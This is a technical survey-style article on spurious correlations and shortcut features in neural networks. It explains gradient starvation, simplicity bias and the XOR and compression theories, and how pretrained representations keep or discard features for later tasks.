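# Spurious correlations and shortcut features in pretraining

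## What it means for a network to use, keep or ignore a feature

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a property of the training examples and the correct answer that holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. A neural network can come to depend on such a link, and it can also miss properties it could have learned. Developers often adapt a network trained on one task to another, so what the network learned or missed the first time carries over.

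Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, give a fictional example. Alice trains a network to tell cats from dogs. Bob then adapts only its last layer to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, and gets remarkably good results. Bob may simply be lucky. If people photograph dogs outdoors more often than they do cats, Alice unknowingly solved much of his problem.

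A feature is any property of the input that a network could compute and use, such as the shape of an ear, the colour of a coat or the grass behind the animal. The label is the answer the network should give, here "cat" or "dog". Between the input and the answer, the network has layers of adjustable weights, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The numbers these layers produce for a photograph are the network's representation of it. Alice's task is the pretraining task and Bob's is the later task. Bob froze Alice's weights and trained a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a threshold), called a linear probe, on the representation they produce. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for looking inside networks, but they can also adapt a network to a new task with little compute. Full fine-tuning,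 in which Bob would continue training all of Alice's weights on his own photographs, takes more compute.

Mohamud and Brink also tried a version of this with real photographs. Their cat and dog network, which classified about 94% of its own test images correctly, did well at separating camels from beds and cattle from beds without further training. It did slightly worse than guessing at separating coffee from coins until they retrained the last layer. They suppose the link is scenery, since camels and dogs are mostly outdoors and beds and cats mostly indoors. That is plausible, but a camel also looks more like a dog than a bed does, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

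### Core features, shortcuts and the waterbirds

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Scenery is a poor guide to whether an animal is a dog, but Bob's task is entirely about scenery. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) builds its definitions on this. It starts from a task and the input features relevant to solving that task as intended. Any correlation between the answer and any other feature is spurious, even if the correlation is perfect. A core feature defines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data and is easy to learn, but fails when conditions change.

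Some spurious correlations exist in the world, for example because ducks spend more time on water than sparrows do. Others come from how people gathered the data, such as when one photographer signed all the duck pictures. Collecting more pictures in the same way doesn't remove either kind.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa et al. (2019) built what has become the standard test case. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained a network to sort waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, which makes the background a shortcut for the core feature, the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

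After ordinary training the network classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%. Researchers use this worst-group accuracy to detect reliance on a shortcut, because the shortcut usually points to the wrong label in the worst group. Perfect training accuracy can't rule out such reliance, since a large network can memorise a few dozen exceptions and still go by the background everywhere else.

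A horse named Clever Hans showed the same problem in Germany in the early 1900s. He appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people concluded that there was no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been responding to small changes in the questioner's posture and face, which relaxed at the correct tap. Asking more questions would not have exposed this as long as someone who knew the answer stood in view.

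In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain why the usual way of testing networks can fail to show which rule a network has learned. Developers typically split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, so a correlation that holds in one part also holds in the other. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three pass a test drawn from the same source, and nothing in the training data marks one of them as the intended rule. The network had learned to use position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

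A test can reveal a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues chose which background to paste each bird onto, so they could build a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The 97.3% accuracy is roughly what a test from the same source as the training data would have given.

### Three meanings of "ignored"

Saying that a network ignores a feature can mean three things, each a stronger claim than the last. The feature may be unused, meaning that the output does not depend on it. If the feature is the scenery behind an animal, for example, swapping the scenery never changes the answer. The feature may be unreadable, meaning that a linear probe cannot recover it from the representation. (The probe's accuracy is called the feature's decodability.) Or it may be unrecoverable, meaning that modest fine-tuning cannot bring it back. Evidence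 for one of these claims is not evidence for the next.

Mohamud and Brink's simplest model of Alice's network is small enough to show why. Each photograph consists of two numbers, x₁ for the animal and x₂ for the scene. The network computes

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and then turns v·h into a probability of "dog". The true label depends on x₁ alone. If animal and scene are uncorrelated, training leaves w₂ at zero. If they are correlated, w₂ grows with the correlation, until both weights are equally large. The reason is a penalty on large weights, which is common in training. When x₁ and x₂ always agree, the weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) give identical predictions, but their squares add up to 1 in one case and to ½ in the other, so the penalty favours spreading the weight.

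In the uncorrelated case with w₂ = 0, the scene is unused. Bob's probe can't read it either, because the probe receives only h, which is a multiple of x₁. If the representation instead holds both x₁ and x₂, and Alice's last layer puts zero weight on x₂, her answers don't change. The scene is still unused, but Bob's probe can now read it perfectly.

Real networks tend to resemble this roomier version. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could decode colour, shape and texture even from untrained networks, and training on one of these only partly suppressed the others. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A small non-linear probe could still decode the tense of new sentences with about 80%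 accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Much of that information came from word representations trained beforehand on other text. How strongly a network represents a feature is also a poor measure of how much it uses that feature. Lampinen (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, reports that networks represent simple or early-learned features more strongly than others they compute equally well.

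The waterbird networks sit somewhere between using the bird and ignoring it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on their own versions of the images:

| Share of training images in which the background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey background |
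|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even a network trained with no exceptions to the link between bird and background recognises the birds once the background is removed. The network's scores for bird and background roughly add up, so a strong background can outweigh a bird that the network has recognised. These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and may have learned to recognise birds there, but Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

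A probe can also succeed on a feature the network doesn't compute, if that feature correlates with one the network does compute. Suppose nearly all the dogs in Bob's photographs are outdoors. Then his probe can classify scenes well from h = x₁, although the network computes nothing about scenery. The probe relies on a shortcut, so it will label a photograph of a dog on a sofa as outdoors. A fair test of the probe needs data in which animal and scene vary independently.

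Fine-tuning can also recover a feature that cannot be read from the network's representation. In the example with the single number h, w₂ = 0. If Bob fine-tunes every weight, each one changes in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. For w₂, the gradient on one photograph is (p − y)·v·x₂, where p is the predicted probability and y is the correct label. Bob's label depends on x₂, so these terms do not cancel out over his photographs, and w₂ moves away from zero at the first step, provided v is not zero.

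Recovery fails if the scene has to pass through two weights in a row and both are exactly zero. Each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor, so both gradients are zero and neither weight ever changes. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) gives a similar result for a linear model of fine-tuning, in which a feature that is at zero when pretraining ends stays there throughout. But this failure depends on the weights being exactly zero. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) start with one spare unit whose weights are tiny and random instead of zero. They prove that fine-tuning can then learn a feature missing from the pretrained representation, using a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, however many features pretraining had already found. Their proof relies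 on the idealisation that the last layer adapts infinitely faster than the layer below it.

Whether a feature counts as unrecoverable therefore depends on the procedure. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto began training on degraded images to imitate a cataract. They concluded that if the defect lasted too long, no amount of later training on clear images could repair the damage. Pawlak reproduced the damage in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025). When he switched to clear images, he also reset the learning rate, which governs the size of each training step, to its high initial value, and most of the damage disappeared. So the damage was not permanent, though repairing it took 160 passes through the full dataset, much more than modest fine-tuning.

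Fine-tuning can also make a model appear to have lost an ability it still has. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe could still detect abilities that seemed to have vanished from a model's output, and that these abilities came back after a few training steps.

### Two dangers for a later task, and a benefit

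Bob's network may lack a feature he needs because Alice's training did not favor keeping it. It may also still use a feature he does not want, as when his scene classifier actually detects dogs. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) documents cases in which a pretrained model's biases persist after adaptation, while *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that changes to the fine-tuning data can counteract them.

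Reducing one of these two dangers increases the other. A representation that keeps every feature probably contains what Bob needs, but it also contains every shortcut he could use. Alice also has good reasons to discard some features. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, an object recogniser should ignore where the object is in the picture. Discarding features becomes a problem when it makes the network insensitive to things that matter.

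Ignoring features also protects against noise, since any irrelevant input a network responds to is a source of error. In another experiment, Mohamud and Brink joined pairs of digit images side by side and trained Alice's network to name the left digit. The right digit was chosen independently. Setting the weights on the right half to zero before training raised the network's accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.14 to 1.69 percentage points.

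Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, calculated how much a network can gain by ignoring irrelevant input directions when the label depends on only one of d directions. As the network trains, it becomes nearly insensitive to the others, and its test error falls with the number of training examples p as p^(−β), where β = (2d − 1)/(3d − 2). A comparable network whose weights barely move in training cannot learn to ignore those directions, and its β is d/(3d − 2). When d is large, these exponents approach 2/3 and 1/3, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 4.6 for the first network and 2.2 for the second.

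That calculation assumes that a single direction carries the whole label. Paccolat and colleagues note that on ordinary image benchmarks, fully connected networks (in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer below) do not generally gain from adapting their features. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) studies the case where a network comes to rely on only a few features and fits its training data too closely.

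## Theory: how an easy feature stops a harder one from being learned

In the waterbird photographs, the bird always predicts the right label, while the background does so only 95% of the time. A search for the best predictor would therefore select the bird. Training a network instead makes many small adjustments to the weights, each in proportion to the remaining error, so a feature that removes most of the error early leaves little to drive learning of the other features.

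### The arithmetic of gradient starvation

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the network output a number ŷ whose sign is its answer. The product m = yŷ is called the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. Developers commonly train classifiers on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which for two classes is the same as the cross-entropy loss. For any weight w, the gradient of this loss on one photograph is

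−σ(−m) · y · ∂ŷ/∂w, where σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m).

The factor σ(−m) scales the photograph's training signal equally for every weight in the network. Before training, the margin m is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once the background has raised m to 4, the factor is about 0.018, some 28 times smaller. This reduction, called gradient starvation, weakens the signal even to weights that could have learned to detect the bird.

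In an invented example, a linear model has two inputs that always agree with the label y, an easy feature x₁ = 10y and a harder feature x₂ = y, and both weights start at zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so w₁ grows ten times as fast as w₂, and x₁'s contribution to the margin grows a hundred times as fast as x₂'s. If the model trains on both inputs for as long as it would need to reach a margin of 4 on x₂ alone, it reaches a margin of 8.7, but x₂ contributes less than 0.09 to that margin.

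The factor stays large for exceptions to the shortcut. If a waterbird stands on land and the background has pushed its margin to −4, the factor is 0.98. When 5% of the photographs are such exceptions, they supply about three-quarters of the remaining signal. A network can use that signal either to learn to recognise the bird or to memorise the exceptions one by one.

### The formal account and a penalty on confidence

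In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) first trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and placed its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), other common regularisers and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

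To say what a feature is inside a network with many weights, they used the neural tangent kernel. If a network is very wide, each weight moves so little in training that the output is almost a linear function of the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a fixed list of numbers for each input x, so the network acts as a linear model with these lists as input instead of the photographs. The kernel is the dot product of the lists for two inputs, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀). It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x.

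Pezeshki and colleagues stacked the lists into a matrix Φ with one row per training example, multiplied each row by its label, and applied a singular value decomposition, YΦ = USVᵀ. This splits the matrix into separate patterns, and each pattern is a feature in their sense. A column of U gives the weight of the feature in each example, and the singular value s gives the feature's strength. The trained network's response to feature j is z_j*. Feature i starves feature j if

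dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

meaning that a stronger feature i leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature j.

Their main theorem covers two features of unequal strength, each belonging mostly to one group of examples but also appearing slightly in the other. In this case, the stronger feature starves the weaker one. As in the arithmetic above, the stronger feature helps a little with the examples that the weaker one depends on, so those examples count for less. If the two features shared no examples, or were equally strong, the equations would separate and the proof would not apply. The theorem concerns the end point of training with weight decay, so longer training does not undo the effect.

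The same equations suggest a remedy. Each example has a variable α, which at the optimum equals its factor σ(−m). With weight decay of strength λ and learning rate η, the vector of these variables follows

dα/dt = η[log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) α U S² Uᵀ].

The matrix US²Uᵀ mixes the examples, so progress on one changes the signal from another. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on the weights, (λ/2)‖θ‖², with a penalty on the outputs, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖², which they call spectral decoupling. The best weights then contain an extra factor S⁻², which cancels S². Only α/λ remains in the last term, so each example's variable evolves independently.

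In this linear approximation, every example settles at the same margin m, which satisfies σ(−m) = λm and is about 1.6 for λ = 0.1. The network can reduce the loss on a difficult example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses, or by learning a new one. Extra confidence is now penalized on all the examples that the old feature already classifies, so learning a new feature becomes the better option.

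They tested the penalty on ordinary networks, whose features do change in training:

| Test | Ordinary training | With spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, with the link between colour and label reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs, worst group (blond men) | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), altered to mislead the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |

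In the digit test, the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%, out of a possible 75% because a quarter of the labels were wrong. A network trained with the spectral decoupling penalty still learned colour. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the colour, the networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both relied on the colour. The network trained with the penalty was much less confident in the colour, and the digit's shape could outweigh it.

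Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. In their view, the problem is that once a network follows the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They consider learning to follow the arrows harmless in itself.

The accuracy gains depended on knowing about the shortcut. The researchers chose the settings for the digit test by looking at the test condition itself, and for the faces they tuned four settings to maximize the worst group's accuracy. The results show that a penalty on outputs can change which features a network relies on, but not that a developer unaware of the shortcut would have found the right settings.

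### Shortcuts as the top directions of the kernel

Gradient starvation depends on a loss whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found that shortcuts dominate even under squared error, which has a fixed target and so does not reward ever larger margins.

A kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns across the inputs that training changes independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue κ. Under squared error, the error along an eigenfunction shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so an eigenfunction with ten times the eigenvalue is learned in a tenth of the time. On the training examples, these eigenvalues are the squared strengths s² of Pezeshki and colleagues. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024), by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, also uses the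 kernel to study availability.

Lim and colleagues analysed a linear network whose data fall into clusters. In the waterbird example, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land form two large clusters, and the exceptions form two small ones. They proved that a direction close to the centre of a large cluster has a large eigenvalue, so the network first learns the features of the large clusters, which are the shortcuts.

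A head start would not matter if the other features eventually caught up. The researchers therefore also calculated the weight that each cluster's direction receives once training has converged. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the size of that weight is

π/(v + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the variance within clusters. Take v = 0.1, with shares of 47.5% for each large cluster and 2.5% for each small one. The weights are then 0.83 and 0.20. The network would misclassify about 1.5% of the examples in the large clusters and about 30% of those in the small ones. With no variance at all, both weights would be 1 and the shares would not matter. The formula contains only shares and no count of examples, so collecting more photographs in the same proportions changes nothing.

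This result limits what spectral decoupling can do, because Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty on outputs grows stronger, the balance between features in a linear network approaches the balance under squared error, which still favours the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues had conjectured that squared error makes networks more robust because it avoids gradient starvation. Avoiding starvation may help, but it does not remove the preference for the larger clusters. In tests on waterbirds and celebrity faces without the group-by-group tuning that Pezeshki and colleagues had used, Lim and colleagues found that shortcut learning persisted under both squared error and spectral decoupling.

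The evidence from real networks is less clear-cut than the theorem. Lim and colleagues measured how well the true labels line up with the top eigenfunctions of a network's kernel, and did the same for "shortcut labels" that they built by inspecting the network's own test predictions. The shortcut labels lined up better on average, but on waterbirds the difference under cross-entropy was only 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 over five runs. In another test with smaller birds and no pretraining, labels based only on the background lined up worse than the true labels, yet the network's final predictions were closer to the background labels. The network had begun by classifying every image as a landbird, the more common class, and this first shortcut kept the measure from detecting the background shortcut.

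Lim and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by training a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to tell dogs from cats in photographs where 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. Starting from random weights, the network relied on the shortcut labels, which counted only dark cats as cats and every other animal as a dog. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, it relied more on the true labels, which now lined up better with the top eigenfunctions. Which feature is easy therefore depends on the starting weights. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had a large advantage on this task. On waterbirds and celebrity faces, the same kind of pretrained network still favoured the shortcut.

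*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies similar reasoning to transformers. It assumes that the loss has much higher curvature along directions that encode syntax than along those that encode meaning. The gradient then points mostly along the syntactic directions, so the network learns meaning much more slowly. The paper calls this gradient starvation, but in its calculation learning syntax takes no signal away from meaning, and the network would finish learning meaning with enough further training.

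### Why one straight feature can outweigh many curved ones

All the theorems so far treat a network as linear, either in its inputs or in its weights. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) drops this restriction for networks with a single hidden layer. It distinguishes a lazy regime, in which the weights barely move and the kernel stays fixed, from a rich regime, in which the network forms new features. The size of the initial weights determines which regime applies.

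In their data, each input coordinate is independent of the others once the label is known. One coordinate separates the classes with a simple threshold, positive for one class and negative for the other. The rest require a nonlinear rule. For example, a coordinate might be 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. At least one of these nonlinear coordinates is also enough by itself to classify every example correctly.

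They proved that an infinitely wide network in the rich regime, if its training converges, ends up depending only on the straight coordinate, no matter how many curved coordinates there are. The proof builds on an earlier result that such training converges to the function with the largest possible smallest margin for a fixed total amount of weight. The straight coordinate gives the most margin per unit of weight, so putting any weight on the curved ones would reduce that margin. In Mohamud and Brink's two-number model, by contrast, a penalty on large weights spread the weight over both features, because both were straight.

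The straight coordinate in this theorem predicts the label without exception and need not be spurious. The harm comes from relying on one feature when using several would make the network more robust. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had already found such extreme reliance in specially built datasets.

Morwani and colleagues also looked for the effect on top of a pretrained network, as when developers reuse a model. They froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which converts each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers to classify waterbirds. Three directions in this 2,048-dimensional space accounted for nearly all of the small network's 91.9% accuracy. Accuracy was still 91.5% when the researchers replaced everything outside these directions with values from another photograph, but fell to 62.5%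 when they replaced only the three directions.

A second network, trained without those directions, still classified the birds with high accuracy, so the frozen representation contained useful information that the first network did not use. About 15% of the second network's mistakes did not overlap with the first's, compared with 3% for two networks trained in the usual way. The experiment does not show what the three directions encode, so they may represent the bird, the background or a mixture of the two.

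### An XOR signal beside a linear shortcut

Morwani and colleagues describe the end point of training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow training step by step in a network with two layers of weights, both trained in the ordinary way.

Each example consists of d numbers, all −1 or +1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR), and neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. The other numbers are noise. Without the shortcut, a network of this kind can learn XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d, as Glasgow proved in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2024).

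Training with the shortcut goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR pattern also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, which is a hundredfold for d = 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is almost always the third number.
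3. Most of the training time falls in the last phase. The majority of examples now have large margins, so growth of the shortcut slows down. The large shortcut weights also suppress the growth of the XOR weights exponentially.

After about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR alone, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the exceptions as d increases. The network gets the exceptions wrong because it follows the shortcut on them too.

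The theorem requires the fraction of exceptions, q, to shrink faster than 1/log d. Only the last phase needs this condition, because the core feature still receives substantial signal unless exceptions are very rare. The majority raises the shortcut weight and the exceptions lower it, and these effects balance when the majority's factor σ(−m) has fallen to q. The core feature agrees with the label in both groups, so its total signal is then 2q(1 − q). With 5% exceptions, this is 0.095, about a fifth of the initial 0.5. With 0.1% exceptions, it is 0.002, or 1/250 of the initial value.

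LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for what happens when q stays constant. In a simulation with d = 100 and 10% exceptions, the shortcut dominated throughout the run they show. With a larger share of exceptions, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and around step 500 several units learned the XOR pattern. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, but the shortcut remained in a separate set of units.

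They also solved a simplified model of a single unit, in which the XOR weight always overtakes the shortcut weight eventually. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, their formula gives a waiting time, measured in steps times learning rate, of about 18 when 5% of examples are exceptions and about 400 when 0.1% are. In this model the core feature is always learned eventually, but the delay can be longer than any training run.

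For a later task, the separate sets of units matter more than the delay. A network that has learned the two features in separate units contains the core feature even if its output still relies on the shortcut, and LaBonte and Muthukumar note that last-layer retraining depends on this. The waterbird networks of Kirichenko and colleagues could recognise birds even after training on data with no exceptions to the shortcut, the case where the XOR theorem predicts that the core feature is missing. But those networks started from ImageNet weights, and birds are probably easier to detect than an XOR because single parts of the image already correlate with the label. The theorem shows that a shortcut can keep a network from learning a hard feature, but not that it usually does.

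### Learning as compression

The accounts above follow the weights. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead ask which rule gives the shortest description of the training labels. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of N photographs to a receiver who already has the photographs. The sender can first transmit a rule and then the information needed to correct the rule's predictions. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the cost is

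total bits = bits for the rule + N × excess bits per example.

The excess is the number of extra bits needed to encode each label because the rule predicts worse than the best possible rule. Marty and colleagues hypothesise that a network trained on N examples ends up with the rule that has the lowest total.

In an invented example, a shortcut rule takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.30 bits per example, while a core rule takes 1,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05 bits per example. The core rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits on each example, so the totals are equal at N = 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. The core rule gives the shorter total description only when there are more examples than that.

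More data is not always better, however. Imagine that the photographs come from many photographers, each with a distinctive watermark, and that some photograph mostly waterbirds. A rule that also recognises every watermark predicts slightly better than the bird alone whenever the bird is hard to make out. It takes many bits to describe, and it fails on pictures from new photographers. Suppose it costs 5,000 bits and has an excess of 0.01:

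| Training examples | Shortcut rule | Core rule | Rule with watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,050 | 5,010 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **1,500** | 5,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | **15,000** |

With fewer than 3,600 examples, compression favours an unreliable rule that is too simple. Between 3,600 and 100,000, it favours the rule that would also work elsewhere. Above 100,000, it favours the watermark rule, which is also unreliable but too elaborate.

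Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits with watermarks along one edge. They estimated the length of each rule's description from how many examples a network needs to learn the rule when no other feature predicts the label. They then trained networks on all the features together, with different amounts of data, and recorded when the networks switched from relying on one feature to relying on another. Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to the digit's shape earlier when the colours were noisier, and to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns.

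The account defines "simple" as "quick to learn", so it does not explain why colour is simpler than shape. It can be tested, though, because it predicts the outcome of a competition between features from measurements of each feature alone. Its candidate rules share no features, so it predicts sudden switches between rules, but the networks switched gradually.

Under the compression account, certain rules take fewer additional bits to describe after pretraining, because the network already contains some structure. If pretraining reduced the core rule in the example from 1,000 bits to 300, the network would switch to it at 800 examples instead of 3,600. That would fit Lim and colleagues' results with dogs and cats. But pretraining could just as well reduce the bits needed for the watermark rule, and the network would then adopt that rule sooner.

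### Do more data and more training help?

In all of these accounts, a network learns the easier feature first, and which feature is easier depends on both the data and the network. The accounts seem to differ on whether the problem goes away. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) add batch size as a factor in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They model training examples as players that choose which part of the network to train. In their model, computing each step from all the examples at once favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the core feature. In an experiment with digits, they also found that networks trained with smaller batches relied less on colour. Their model assumes squared error and a network that already has separate parts for the two features.

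| Account | Setting | Can more training or data bring in the core feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Linearised network with weight decay | More training cannot, because the effect is present at the optimum |
| Lim and colleagues | Linear network, unlimited clustered data | Not while the proportions stay the same |
| Morwani and colleagues | Infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained to convergence | No, if the simple feature is always right |
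| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Two-layer network, new examples at every step | Not in the usual time if exceptions vanish; probably yes if their share is constant and large enough |
| Marty and colleagues | Idealised compression of the labels | Yes, but still more data can bring in complex unreliable features |
| Li and colleagues | Separate parts for each feature, squared error | It depends on the batch size |

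Much of the disagreement can be explained by how often the easy feature is wrong. In the setting of Morwani and colleagues it is never wrong, so it requires no excess bits, and the compression account likewise predicts that no amount of data will replace it. When exceptions exist, both the XOR model and the compression account predict that the harder feature takes longer to learn as exceptions become rarer. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time requires about 0.29 excess bits per example, and one that is right 99.9% of the time requires about 0.011. If a perfect core rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives a shorter total description after about 3,100 examples in the first case and about 79,000 in the second.

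The linear network of Lim and colleagues never recovers from relying on the shortcut, although its data contain exceptions. Variance within clusters makes the core feature an imperfect predictor of the label, so the shortcut adds information, and relying on it reduces the average error on data with the same proportions. This resembles the watermark rule, which more data reinforces. Changing the proportions would help, but adding more data with the same proportions would not.

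The conflict over batch size is harder to resolve. LaBonte and Muthukumar also train on random batches and find that the shortcut dominates, but their proof requires batches much larger than the number of inputs. Such batches have little randomness, so the theorem does not apply to the claim about small ones. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares different update rules and raises a separate problem. Even without a shortcut, a network can fit noise in its training data, so success on the training set does not guarantee that it has learned the signal.

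Most of these theories assume one label with two values, one easy feature and one hard feature. Real pretraining breaks these assumptions. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and a language model predicts a new word at every position. A background that separates one pair of classes may not separate another, so a feature that receives no training signal from some examples can receive plenty from others. This should make starvation less complete than in the two-class theorems, though none of them proves it.

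Real networks are also deeper than those in the proofs, and their kernels change during training. Morwani and colleagues restricted their theorem to one hidden layer because researchers understand the training of deeper networks much less well. Developers also stop training long before it converges, so the order in which a network learns features matters more than the solution it would eventually reach. The proofs start from random or zero weights, while training on a later task starts from weights shaped by an earlier one. The dog and cat experiment shows that the starting weights can decide which feature the network uses.

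## Theory: what training on one task leaves for another

When Bob reuses Alice's network, his training starts from her final weights. In Mohamud and Brink's model with two inputs, x₁ for the animal and x₂ for the scene, we can calculate how much of the scene her weights encode.

### How much of the scene Alice keeps

Mohamud and Brink used the logistic loss. Squared error gives much the same picture and has the advantage of an exact solution. Let x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, let α be their correlation, and let Alice's target be x₁ itself. With a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights and plenty of data, her best weights are

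w = (S + λI)⁻¹ S b.

Here S is the covariance matrix, with ones on the diagonal and α elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and b = (1, 0) holds the weights that define her target. The weight on the scene works out as

w₂ = λα / ((1 + λ)² − α²).

Without a penalty, λ is zero and so is w₂, for any correlation short of a perfect one. Correlation alone therefore doesn't make Alice use the scene, because x₂ has nothing to add once x₁ is in the model. (In a small sample, x₂ can still get some weight by chance.)

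The penalty changes this because it shrinks the difference between the weights more than their sum. It multiplies the sum w₁ + w₂ by (1 + α)/(1 + α + λ) and the difference w₁ − w₂ by (1 − α)/(1 − α + λ). For α = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the sum keeps 95% of its size and the difference keeps only 50%, so weight moves from the animal to the scene.

Suppose that Bob's label is the sign of x₂, that both inputs are normally distributed, and that he goes by the sign of Alice's output h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. His accuracy is then ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between h and x₂. For λ = 0.1:

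| Correlation α | Alice's weights | Bob's accuracy | Bob's accuracy if Alice used x₁ alone | Bob's accuracy if the correlation later vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.885, 0.052) | 68% | 67% | 52% |
| 0.9 | (0.725, 0.225) | 89% | 86% | 60% |

Guessing gives 50%, so at α = 0.9 Bob gains 39 points over guessing. About 36 of those points come from the animal acting as a proxy for the scene, and only about 3 from the weight that Alice put on the scene itself. If people start to photograph dogs indoors as often as outdoors, most of Bob's gain disappears (last column).

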